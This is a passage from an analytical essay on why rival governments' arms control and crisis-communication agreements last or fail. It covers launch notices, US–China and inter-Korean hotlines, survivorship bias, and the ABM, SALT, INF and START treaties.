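The comparison is an imperfect test, though, because the two agreements end differently. New START had an expiry date, so somebody had to act to save it. The 1988 agreement has no end date, and a government that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, which makes withdrawal a poor way to show sudden anger. Inaction therefore let the limits lose their legal force but kept the launch notices in place. Russia also had not abandoned the limits when the treaty expired. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said on February 11 that Moscow would respect them for as long as the United States did.

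The launch notices also survived partly because the two governments put them in a separate agreement in 1988. If the governments had left the notices in the draft START treaty, the notices might have ended along with the treaty's limits.

### A notice that Washington cannot get from Beijing

In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific. It came down about 300 kilometers east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). China had warned several countries and restricted traffic in the area. In August, the United States and forty other governments called on every country that launches long-range missiles to give at least 24 hours' notice. Without naming China, they complained that recent tests in the Pacific had not followed normal practice.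 They argued that such notices do not limit a country's military development or operations, according to *Балістичні ракети та ризик ядерної війни* (2026), by the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom.

Russia's Foreign Ministry called the US appeal for notice of missile launches legally unsound and muddled. It added that the appeal was not addressed to Russia, which already sends these notices to the United States, as RT reported in *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

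China has a launch notice agreement with Russia but, as of 2023, had none with the United States. Notifying the United States would require no more equipment or effort than notifying Russia. China may think a notice would reveal more to a rival than to a friendly government, or it may object to routine military communication that senior officials don't supervise. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think China would have to overcome that habit. In either case, low financial cost was not enough to produce an agreement.

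### The warning center that never opened

In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a joint center in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share data on missile launches from their warning systems. The center would have let each side check the other's sensor data in cases that notices don't cover, such as a third country firing a rocket without telling anyone, or one side's sensors registering a launch that had not happened.

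The center never opened. Accounts usually attribute this to disputes over taxes and legal liability, and later to worsening relations as well. The plan required more than launch notices do, because shared data can reveal how well a country's sensors work, and a skeptic can argue that it required too much. But it limited no weapons, and both presidents had accepted it. No confrontation on the scale of October 1973 ended the project, and no scare like the Cuban missile crisis, which had revived the hotline proposal, forced Washington and Moscow to settle their disputes over the center.

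## Cheap pledges and channels that failed in crises

The promises that Washington and Moscow exchanged in 1972 and 1973 were even cheaper than the hotline. They needed no equipment, operators or inspectors, and neither government had to reveal anything. The telephone lines and military talks that the United States has with China, and that the two Koreas used to have with each other, also cost very little. Yet the promises had little visible effect when a crisis came, and the channels have often gone silent when relations were at their worst. A low cost was therefore not enough to carry a measure through a crisis.

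### Two promises of restraint

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow on May 29, 1972, four days after the naval agreement. They promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and to exercise restraint, and they agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with these aims. The document did not define that term or set up a procedure for complaints.

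The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War grew out of the same summit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides exchanged general ideas in its last session and kept talking until Brezhnev visited the United States the following June. Kissinger, who negotiated for Nixon, thought the first Soviet draft was a trap to make the United States renounce using nuclear weapons. After more than a year of bargaining he had a text he could accept, but he later doubted it had been worth the effort.

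Article IV contains the main promise (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974). If relations between the two powers, or between either of them and another country, appeared to involve a risk of nuclear conflict, they would "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert it. The same duty applied if a quarrel between other countries threatened to draw them into a nuclear war. But according to an official summary, *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the agreement did not affect alliance obligations or countries' right to defend themselves.

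The Yom Kippur War began on October 6, 1973, less than four months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Soviet leaders had learned of the coming attack a few days earlier and begun flying Soviet families out of Egypt and Syria, but they did not warn Washington. During the war, each superpower flew weapons to its own side. They did consult, and Kissinger went to Moscow on October 20 to work out the terms of a cease-fire. But Johnson and Kosygin had also consulted in 1967, when no agreement required it.

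On the night of October 24, after Brezhnev threatened to send troops alone, the United States put its forces on alert before answering his letter. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement's promise of immediate consultation. Still, both governments could have claimed to be keeping the agreement, because Brezhnev had proposed joint action before making his threat and Washington could cite the self-defense clause. An agreement that allowed both claims can't have restrained either side very much.

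These promises do not clearly refute the skeptics, because neither government withdrew from them. The 1973 agreement has no expiry date, and it was so easy to ignore that nobody had to renounce it. It was cheap and probably marginal, and it remained in force, which is how skeptics see the hotline.

However, these promises were "cheap" only to sign, and would have been hard to keep in October 1973. To warn Washington, Moscow would have had to reveal its allies' surprise attack, and consulting Moscow before raising the alert would have delayed what Washington saw as its best means of deterring a Soviet landing. The hotline requires much less in a crisis, since a government only has to deliver a message. A skeptic who wants to predict which agreements will last therefore has to measure what governments would give up by keeping them in a crisis, which is close to asking what each would gain by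 breaking them.

### Talks and telephones between Washington and Beijing

The US–China channels are a better test because governments have suspended them. In January 1998 the two defense ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for yearly talks on safety at sea and in the air. A consultant to the American delegation wrote in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Americans kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase recalled the Cold War. The agreement copied the private annual reviews from the 1972 US–Soviet agreement but left out the signals that American and Soviet captains used to show their intentions.

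Other arrangements filled this gap. A code drafted in 2000 for navies in the western Pacific included such signals. In November 2014 the American and Chinese defense ministers signed a memorandum with rules of behavior, including the 1972 agreement's ban on simulated attacks. The two countries had agreed in 1998 to set up a direct line between their presidents, and in 2008 they added a telephone link between their defense ministries.

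These channels have done poorly in crises. In May 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's calls for several days. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held the crew for eleven days until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The maritime talks survived the crisis but had no evident part in ending it. According to Pedrozo, they took up the collision at a special meeting in Guam that September and again in Beijing in December.

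In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims. China canceled the maritime talks and two other series of military meetings while its forces were exercising around the island. The following February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The equipment evidently worked, but China declined the call, saying that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

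President Xi Jinping agreed to reopen military contacts when he met President Biden in November 2023. The maritime talks resumed the next year, but the telephone links were restored less successfully. *U.S., China seek direct military communications to ‘deconflict and de-escalate’* (2025), an article in the US military magazine The Watch, quotes a *Politico* report that the talks had not produced a reliable crisis link at any level.

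### Why Beijing might not answer

American officials have usually wanted these contacts more than Chinese officials have, so Beijing can show its anger by withholding them. According to the Naval Institute article, the interruptions have usually followed American actions over Taiwan. Beijing can also ask for something in return for resuming contact. In the months after the balloon incident, it refused a meeting between defense ministers and complained about American sanctions on its own minister.

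The Naval Institute article attributes the interruptions partly to the agreements' rank. Washington and Moscow signed the naval rules as governments, while the Chinese agreements are between defense ministries, and the central leadership can order its ministry to break them off. But Jiang also left the 1998 presidential line unused in 1999, which weakens this explanation because that line was not a ministry's project. A higher-level signature might make a suspension more embarrassing, but it wouldn't make Chinese leaders want to talk.

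China also has a reason to dislike the safety rules themselves. American ships and aircraft gather intelligence in its exclusive economic zone, the belt up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a country controls fishing and minerals. Beijing considers this hostile, although Washington considers it lawful. Safer encounters would let the United States continue these patrols at less risk, so China benefits from leaving some danger in place. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who became head of US forces in the region, said that Beijing wanted "to create tense, uncomfortable situations" in the hope that the Americans would leave.

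Paparo is an adversary describing Chinese motives, but a Chinese analyst makes a related complaint. Zhang (2025), in *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management*, writes that China cannot accept an American habit of creating a crisis and then demanding help in managing it, and gives Pelosi's visit as his example. He admits that high-level hotlines have not worked well, but he still urges both sides to use them before and during crises and to spend less time arranging each call.

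Neither government wants another collision off China's coast, but if Paparo is right about Chinese motives, Beijing can gain from the fear of one. Soviet ships, by contrast, gathered intelligence near American forces all over the world, so rules that made American surveillance safer also protected Soviet surveillance.

### Pedrozo's case against copying the naval rules

Pedrozo, who worked at the Pentagon during the maritime negotiations with China, argued in 2012 against giving Beijing a version of the 1972 agreement. His best objection was that American and Chinese views on the law of the sea were "diametrically opposed". Washington and Moscow could settle even the Black Sea dispute in 1989 because both wanted their warships to move freely. He expected Beijing to use the negotiations to demand that American forces keep a fixed distance from Chinese territory, and then to push for an end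 to the patrols.

He also pointed out that an agreement between navies would not cover the ships causing most of the trouble. Only one of the five Chinese vessels that interfered with the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable* in March 2009 belonged to the navy. Two cargo ships tried to snag the *Impeccable*'s towed cable, then stopped in front of the ship and forced it to make an emergency stop.

Some of his other objections hold up less well now. He worried about raising the Chinese navy's status, partly because the United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China had none. China has since put three into service. He also thought that an agreement modeled on Cold War ones would suggest hostility, that China had broken too many promises to its neighbors, and that existing rules of navigation were enough.

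The 2014 memorandum is a partial test of his argument, since it gave the two militaries many of the rules he had opposed. Dangerous encounters continued, which supports his doubt that another document would change Chinese behavior. But the existing rules hadn't prevented such encounters either, which counts against his confidence in them.

Pedrozo was just as critical of the maritime talks. He said Beijing used them to complain about American patrols and arms sales to Taiwan. Godek and Elmgren are more positive in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, citing the same talks as evidence that Washington and Beijing can keep up a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in it. The talks have continued for most of the time since 1998. They have been useful for reviewing encounters afterwards, but that does not make them available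 in an emergency.

### The channels in 2026

Military contact has increased since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart agreed in late 2025 to set up new channels. The maritime talks met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported. A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, its fourth meeting according to China's defense ministry.

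ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, and that they also planned a channel on AI incidents. The memorandum was still under negotiation in mid-November, and this time the delay seems to have come from Washington. ABC Color's *Estados Unidos y China negocian un acuerdo para prevenir crisis militares* (2026) relays a *South China Morning Post* report that Beijing had proposed the memorandum and wanted to conclude it. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope. One source said the Americans were divided over whether to commit to even a minimally useful version.

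The sources are anonymous, so this account may favor Beijing. If it is accurate, China does not always treat military communication as a favor to the United States. China may want a memorandum now because relations are better, and it still might not answer the telephone in a crisis over Taiwan. According to Kommersant's account of the *SCMP* report, experts consider the existing maritime arrangements suitable for collisions but inadequate for a major crisis.

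### The inter-Korean hotlines

North and South Korea opened their first direct telephone line at the border village of Panmunjom in 1971, and later added others for officials and military officers. Staff on the two sides normally call each other every day, so the South knows within hours if the North has stopped answering. Since 2016 the North has cut off contact four times.

| Contact stopped | Contact restored | What came before |
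|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | January 2018 | Seoul shut a jointly run industrial park after a nuclear test and a rocket launch by the North |
| June 2020 | July 27, 2021 | Activists in the South sent leaflets across the border |
| August 2021 | October 4, 2021 | The South held military exercises with the United States |
| April 2023 | Still cut in late October 2026 | The North gave no public reason |

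In 2020 North Korea cut all official military and political communication lines with the South, and days later it blew up the office where officials from both sides had worked together. That December the South Korean parliament outlawed sending leaflets into the North. When contact resumed the following summer, the South's presidential office described the hotlines as a first step toward better relations, according to TRT World's *Koreas restore cross border communications, seek improved ties*. The North stopped answering again about two weeks later. TRT World's *Two Koreas restore hotline despite North's missile tests* reports that some experts thought the North was trying to extract concessions that autumn by combining missile tests with conditional offers of talks.

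That explanation fits the current silence less well. President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, stopped the South's propaganda broadcasts and banned activists from flying balloons into the North (News, *South Korea vows continued efforts to resume inter-Korean dialogue*, 2026). The North turned off its own loudspeakers but did not restore the telephone lines. At the end of 2023 it had declared the South a hostile state and given up the goal of reunification, so it may want little that it could get by calling Seoul.

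North and South Korea now communicate mainly through public statements. On September 21, 2026, a land mine wounded three South Korean soldiers in the demilitarized zone. The South and the United Nations Command investigated and found that the North had planted mines there deliberately, which the North denied. The UN secretary-general then urged the two sides to restore communication, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *UN urges inter-Korean hotline revival as DMZ tensions grow*. If the investigators are right, a telephone line would not have prevented the explosion, but it might have helped the two armies keep the dispute from growing.

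### Did governments cut these channels because they mattered little?

The Chinese and Korean cases count against the claim that a measure lasts because it is cheap. Keeping a telephone line open costs almost nothing, yet both Beijing and Pyongyang stopped answering. A skeptic can reply that these channels were easy to sacrifice because they were probably never important, since no government would cut a link it needed.

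A simple inequality helps to assess this reply. Suppose that a government would lose v by going without a channel for a while. It gains s from the protest itself and expects concessions worth c for resuming contact. Suspension pays if

s + c > v.

As the skeptic says, a government is more likely to suspend a channel when v, the channel's value to that government, is low. But the concessions it can win by doing so depend on the channel's value to the other side. Suppose a channel is worth 10 units to one government and 100 to its rival. The first government loses only 10 by not answering, and the rival should be willing to make concessions worth up to 100 to restore contact. If the channel were worthless to both, neither would concede anything to restore it, and cutting it would be a poor punishment.

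The suspensions suggest that the channels mattered little to the side that cut them and considerably more to the other side. Washington kept asking for contact, and Seoul made concessions in the hope of restoring it. Other possible motives weaken this as evidence that the channels were useful. Seoul may have wanted the hotlines back as a sign of better relations, whether or not they improved safety. Beijing may have suspended talks to impress its own public, which would work even if the talks were useless.

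The skeptic can add that nothing terrible followed these failures, and that governments can usually find a way to send a message if they want to. China released the American crew in 2001 without the help of a hotline, and no clash followed the unanswered call of 2023. In September 2020, while the Korean lines were cut, North Korean soldiers shot dead a South Korean official at sea, but Kim Jong-un's expression of regret still reached Seoul in a written notice. The South's unification minister recalled the episode in a KBS World report.

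That point is fair for messages that can wait, such as an apology, but it is weaker when two militaries have only minutes or hours to explain what their forces are doing. A few silences that didn't end in disaster also can't show that the risk stayed the same, just as six peaceful crises can't show that the hotline reduced it.

The cases fit the view that a measure lasts when both sides value it and neither gains by suspending it. But this explanation is circular if the only evidence that a government valued a channel is that it kept the channel open. There is independent evidence for China, because Pedrozo described its opposition to American patrols ten years before Pelosi's visit. The evidence for North Korea is weaker, because observers infer what it wants largely from when it stops answering.

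Washington has also used suspension as a signal. After Major Nicholson's death in 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed that year's review of the naval rules from May to November, according to the Naval Institute article. A government could show anger by delaying a meeting and still keep the protection the rules gave its ships, whereas a telephone line offers no protection while one side refuses to answer.

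## Survivorship bias and the agreements the usual examples leave out

People looking for a precedent tend to pick an agreement that lasted. The hotline and the naval rules are well known partly because they outlived the Cold War, while few people remember the arms transfer talks of 1978 or the warning center that never opened. Drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted is called survivorship bias, and it can mislead both sides of this dispute. Skeptics notice that the surviving agreements were cheap, and defenders notice that they served both governments, but neither side can tell whether those traits explain survival without checking whether the failed agreements had them too.

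### The bombers that did not return

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War, when the American military planned to armor its bombers where returning planes had the most holes. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, saw that the engines needed the armor instead. Returning planes had few holes around the engines because planes hit there had usually crashed.

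Casselman writes in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that much of this story is guesswork. Wald's memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), are highly technical and don't advise the military on where to put armor. But his colleague W. Allen Wallis later confirmed that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had worked out how to correct for the missing planes.

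In one worked example, 400 planes leave and 380 return. Of those that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Judging by these planes alone, a hit never brings a plane down. To estimate the real danger, assume that enemy fire downed all 20 missing planes and that every hit was equally dangerous. If q is the chance of surviving one hit, then

0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20.

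Each term on the left is the share of planes that returned with a given number of hits, scaled up to include planes that crashed after the same number. The right side is the share of all planes that took any hits. The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15 percent chance of bringing a plane down.

Wald could make this correction because he knew how many planes had taken off. Nobody has a comparable figure for agreements between rivals. Historians can list the treaties that governments signed, but not every proposal that officials considered and dropped.

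### Choosing cases by their outcome

Social scientists make a related mistake when they study only cases that had the outcome they want to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the claim that repressing labor helps a poor country grow. Many scholars had drawn that conclusion from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while their governments kept tight control over workers. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample it accounted for 7 percent, and the countries that repressed more grew slightly more slowly. This removed the evidence that had made the theory look convincing, though Geddes did not claim to have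 disproved it, since other factors might hide a real effect.

Lists of treaties have the same selection problem as the East Asian result. A scholar who studies East Asia gets a sample full of fast-growing countries without deliberately picking them. Similarly, even a complete list of signed treaties is tilted toward success, because governments seldom sign agreements they expect to break.

Suppose two rivals sign 40 agreements, 32 requiring small concessions and 8 requiring large ones, and a quarter of each kind last. Fifty years later, people remember only the ten that survived. Cooperation between the rivals therefore looks perfectly reliable, although three-quarters of their agreements failed. Because eight of the ten survivors required only small concessions, small concessions also seem to explain why agreements last, even though the agreements requiring large ones survived at the same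 rate.

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that selection bias should worry researchers even when they don't intend to generalize. This applies to someone who only wants to explain why the hotline lasted, since the claim that it lasted because it was cheap implies something about other cheap measures.

### A longer list

Downs and colleagues' list of US agreements since 1945 on arms control and related subjects is a good starting point. It has about seventy entries, from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 to the agreements of January 1993. It includes the hotline and the naval rules, but also the Basic Principles of 1972 and an agreement with Russia about armored blankets for nuclear weapons in transit. Around ten entries are amendments and procedures for the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, so a simple count would give that treaty far too much weight.

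Several entries are hard to classify as having survived or not. Washington and Moscow signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in July 1974, but it did not enter into force until December 1990. The Biological Weapons Convention, which they signed six weeks before the naval rules, is still in force. But *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020) reports that the US government concluded in 1984 that the Soviet Union was maintaining an offensive biological weapons program, and that Russia later acknowledged inheriting one. The convention outlasted the crises of the 1970s and 1980s even though the Soviet Union was secretly breaking its central rule.

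The list also includes cheap measures with a poor record. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 called for advance notice of large military exercises in Europe. Ford, who was a senior State Department official when he wrote, recounts that the United States accused the Soviet Union of withholding the required notice of its Zapad-81 exercise. The exercise took place in September 1981, as the Solidarity crisis was building in Poland. Sending the notice would have cost almost nothing, but Soviet leaders may have wanted to keep the Poles uncertain. Russia later avoided announcing some exercises, involving as many as 100,000 troops, by claiming that its own forces had received no warning of them.

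Those later notices came under the Vienna Document, a set of European rules on military openness dating from 1990. Egel and Vaynman cite it as a measure that endured after relations with Russia worsened, whereas Ford describes Russia as following only parts of it. Both descriptions are fair, so a historian could reasonably count the Vienna Document as a survivor or a failure.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allowed its members to fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. It required governments to give up some secrecy, though it limited no weapons. The United States withdrew in 2020, citing Russian violations. Egel and Vaynman think withdrawing was a mistake, because the flights had given the United States useful information about Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014.

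Scientific and technical exchanges also cost little, but Washington cut them back or let them lapse after Afghanistan and Poland.

### Negotiations that stopped

A list of signed agreements omits the negotiations that never produced one. President Carter opened several with Moscow in 1977 and 1978.

- **Indian Ocean.** The two governments discussed limits on their naval forces in the region. In January 1978 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for postponing the next round because of Soviet activities in the Horn of Africa, where Moscow was helping Ethiopia fight Somalia. Brzezinski, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, recommended going ahead and having the American negotiator deliver a stiff message. Washington later deferred the talks. When Moscow raised the subject again in 1979, one American official suggested replying that there had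 been some progress but too much turmoil in the region, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Policy Review Committee Meeting*.
- **Arms transfers.** The two sides met four times, starting in December 1977, to discuss restraint in selling weapons to developing countries. They agreed on some principles and terms but on no actual limits, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Transfers and Trade*. The talks broke down after Moscow wanted to discuss American arms for the Middle East and Asia, including China.
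- **Anti-satellite weapons.** State Department records place a joint working group on these weapons in 1978 and 1979. It did not produce a treaty.
- **Nuclear tests.** A 1963 treaty had banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but both sides went on testing underground. Carter proposed that they stop all nuclear explosions for five years, including those for "peaceful" purposes such as excavation, and then urge other countries to join, as Leonard (2017) recounts. The talks ended in 1980 without a treaty.

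All four negotiations aimed to restrict weapons or military activity, and all failed, which strengthens the skeptics' case. If historians count only signed agreements with such restrictions, these agreements look more durable than they were.

But proposals that required little of either government stalled as well, including the first hotline talks and the later American proposal for a link between the two militaries. The four negotiations of the Carter years failed partly because the limits would have been hard to keep, and partly because the two governments were competing in Africa and the Middle East. Brzezinski thought this competition had damaged strategic arms control too, saying that "SALT lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden", a region that Ethiopia and Somalia were fighting over. Woodroofe's *Buried in the Sands of the Ogaden* starts its history of the period from this claim. Carter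 and Brezhnev still signed SALT II in June 1979.

### Missile defense, 1972 to 2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 banned nationwide missile defenses and limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The idea was that a country without a nationwide defense would fear retaliation and so have less reason to strike first.

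At first the treaty required both sides to give up little. Podvig and Woolf point out that both governments had already recognized that missile defenses were expensive and did not work well. The Senate had nearly cut off funds for the American program, and the Soviet Union had cut back its own in the late 1960s.

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program aimed at the kind of national missile defense that the treaty prohibited. His administration also began to protest about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty required such radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could warn of an attack but not guide interceptors over the interior. Soviet officials had apparently put the radar inland because the site was convenient, and they claimed it was for tracking objects in space. Three members of Congress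 who visited in 1987 doubted this explanation but largely agreed that the radar would be unsuitable for directing a missile defense.

A Soviet violation strengthened the Reagan administration's case for its own program, so it was not a neutral accuser, but its complaint was correct. Washington insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar and warned that the next treaty on strategic arms could not go forward until it did. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it in September 1989, and his foreign minister admitted "a clear violation".

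The dispute supports both theories of compliance described earlier. The managerial view explains why Washington spent years arguing its case in the treaty's commission instead of withdrawing. But Moscow gave way only when Washington put at risk something Moscow wanted, as the enforcement view predicts.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defenses. The treaty had by then lasted thirty years, through every crisis from 1973 to 1985 and for nineteen years after Reagan announced his missile defense program. That is a long time to keep an agreement that prohibited a system the United States wanted. A skeptic can reply that the technology was not ready for most of that period, so Washington gave up little by waiting.

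### SALT II, the treaty that never took effect

SALT II allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including at most 1,320 ballistic missiles with multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Carter got Brezhnev's signature "only after much difficulty" (American Diplomacy, *Jimmy Carter and SALT II*, 1996), but could not get the Senate's consent after Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan.

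Each government nevertheless said it would observe the limits as long as the other did. Reagan continued this policy after succeeding Carter in 1981, and it lasted through martial law in Poland, the shooting down of the Korean airliner and the death of Major Nicholson. Washington abandoned the policy in 1986. Egel and Vaynman count a new missile, the SS-25, and the encryption of test data as Soviet violations.

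SALT II can therefore count as a failure, because a crisis stopped its ratification, or as a survivor, because two hostile governments mostly kept limits that had no legal force. Downs and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that the limits matched what both sides were already planning. Although the treaty required significant cuts in launchers and bombers, it allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 percent by 1985. Including cruise missiles, each side could increase its total number of weapons by 50 to 70 percent. The treaty's 1972 predecessor also fit existing plans, since it froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction.

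These figures support the skeptics, because an angry government can easily keep observing a treaty that lets it build nearly everything it wants. The limits may still have been useful, since a ceiling can also keep each side from overestimating the other's plans. Podvig and Woolf think both governments valued this predictability even though the treaties seldom forced them to change course.

### Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 to 2019

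The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did more than write down existing plans. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed all of theirs. Each side let the other inspect its bases and keep a permanent watch outside one of its missile factories.

The treaty then stayed in force for nearly three more decades, but Russia probably violated it for part of that time. On Ford's account, Russia perceived a worsening security environment in the early 2000s and by 2004 was openly trying to end or change the treaty. It secretly developed a cruise missile, the 9M729, and began flight tests in 2008. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with armed drones and with missile defense launchers in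 Europe that could also fire cruise missiles. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on August 2, 2019.

Ford was defending his own government's decision, but Podvig and Woolf also think Washington's evidence was convincing, though they criticize how it handled the dispute. The treaty's commission did not meet on the subject until late 2016, and Washington did not name the missile until late 2017. Everyone could agree on where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood, but the two governments never agreed on the basic facts about the 9M729's range. The inspections that might have helped had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

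Both sides signed the treaty after the last of the six Cold War crises, and Podvig and Woolf report that most experts think better relations produced the treaty rather than the reverse. It is therefore weak evidence that a demanding agreement can survive extreme hostility. It does show that such an agreement can last a long time between former enemies, and that it can fail when one of them wants the forbidden weapon again.

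### START and New START

The START treaty of 1991 reduced the warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by almost half. It stayed in force from 1994 until it expired on schedule in 2009, partly because Washington chose not to enforce it strictly. START barred both sides from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested the single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to look different from the old one, but the RS-24 did not, so the two governments agreed that Russia would mark its launchers with paint and attach a red box to each missile's container.

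This is the most flexible form of the managerial view. START survived only because the United States let Russia keep hundreds of warheads that a strict reading of the treaty would have ruled out. A historian who recorded only that START ran its full term would miss that concession.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The State Department found Russia in compliance year after year, and the two countries extended the treaty in 2021. Russia suspended its participation two years later.

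For several years, Russia kept New START while breaking the INF Treaty. Ford's argument that Russian cheating rises and falls with the general level of hostility can't explain this difference. A better explanation is that New START also limited American missiles aimed at Russia. The INF Treaty banned weapons that Russia wanted for use against its neighbors, and as long as the treaty lasted, the United States had no comparable missiles that threatened Russia.

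### Is "shallow" a name for whatever lasted?

Downs and colleagues call the SALT agreements shallow because the limits matched existing plans. They accept that the INF Treaty and START required real cuts, but doubt that these were as deep as they look. Judging their depth requires knowing roughly what Moscow would have done without them, and the Soviet system whose plans would have shown this had collapsed. They write that nobody would judge the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behavior during the Second World War with its behavior afterwards.

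A defender of arms treaties may object that no lasting treaty could count against the theory that agreements last because they are shallow. Its proponents can call a treaty shallow if it requires no cuts, and if it does require them, they can say that relations must have improved, so perhaps it was shallow too.

The suspicion is unfair for SALT. Downs and colleagues judged those agreements by comparing permitted weapons with planned ones, and the comparison would have given the same result if the treaties had collapsed within a year. The suspicion is fairer for INF and START, where Downs and colleagues rely on a change in the Soviet Union that happened after the INF Treaty was signed. But they say only that the question is hard, not that these treaties were shallow, and they acknowledge that deep agreements with little enforcement exist.

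An analyst can avoid circular reasoning by estimating an agreement's depth at a fixed date, separately for each government, and then checking what happened afterward. The ABM Treaty was shallow for both sides in 1972 and became more demanding for Washington after 1983. The INF Treaty was deep in 1987. It probably became easier for Russia to keep in the 1990s, when Russia had little money for new missiles, and harder by 2004, when Moscow wanted to get out of it.

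This sequence mostly supports the theory of Downs and colleagues. Russia cheated on the INF Treaty after the temptation had grown and the inspections had stopped. The ABM Treaty fits the theory less well, since the United States kept the treaty for nearly two decades after deciding that it wanted a national missile defense. But Moscow could have responded to such a defense by building more missiles, and that threat may have been enough to enforce the treaty.

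Shallow limits also give a government little reason to cheat. *Great strategic debate*, an article in *Foreign Policy*, reviewed disputes over the first SALT agreement, the 1974 limit on nuclear tests and the Biological Weapons Convention, and concluded that nobody had gained a significant advantage by cheating. If so, these agreements do not show whether a government would give up a large advantage to keep its word.

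### The cases side by side

The table combines these agreements with the measures from earlier sections. "Cost" means what a government gave up in money, military freedom or secrecy by keeping the agreement.

| Case | Cost | Survival | Evidence of use or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Low | Still existed in 2023 | Twenty messages in June 1967, far fewer later |
| Ban on nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Moderate | Outlasted the Cold War | Both sides moved their tests underground |
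| Accidents Agreement, 1971 | Low | In force | No confirmed accident report |
| Naval rules, 1972 | Low to moderate | In force, but no known review since 2021 | Both navies changed some practices |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | High if kept | In force | Moscow ran a secret program |
| Promises of restraint, 1972 and 1973 | Low to sign, high to keep in a crisis | Never renounced | Little visible effect in October 1973 |
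| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Low at first, higher after 1983 | Ended 2002 | Moscow dismantled a radar |
| European exercise notices, since 1975 | Low | In force, partly ignored | Routine notices, some large exercises withheld |
| SALT II, 1979 | Disputed | Never ratified, largely observed until 1986 | Limits close to existing plans |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | High | Ended 2019 | Both sides destroyed a whole class of missiles |
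| Launch notices, 1988 | Low | Still working in 2026, according to Russia | Routine notices |
| START, 1991 | High | Ran its full term | Deep cuts, one rule loosened |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Moderate, mainly secrecy | US left in 2020 | Useful flights, repeated disputes |
| US–China channels, since 1998 | Low | Interrupted several times | Useful for reviews, poor in crises |
| Joint warning center, 2000 | Moderate, mainly secrecy | Never opened | None |
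| New START, 2010 | High | Suspended 2023, expired 2026 | Both sides kept the limits for years |
| Four negotiations of the Carter years | High | No agreement | None |

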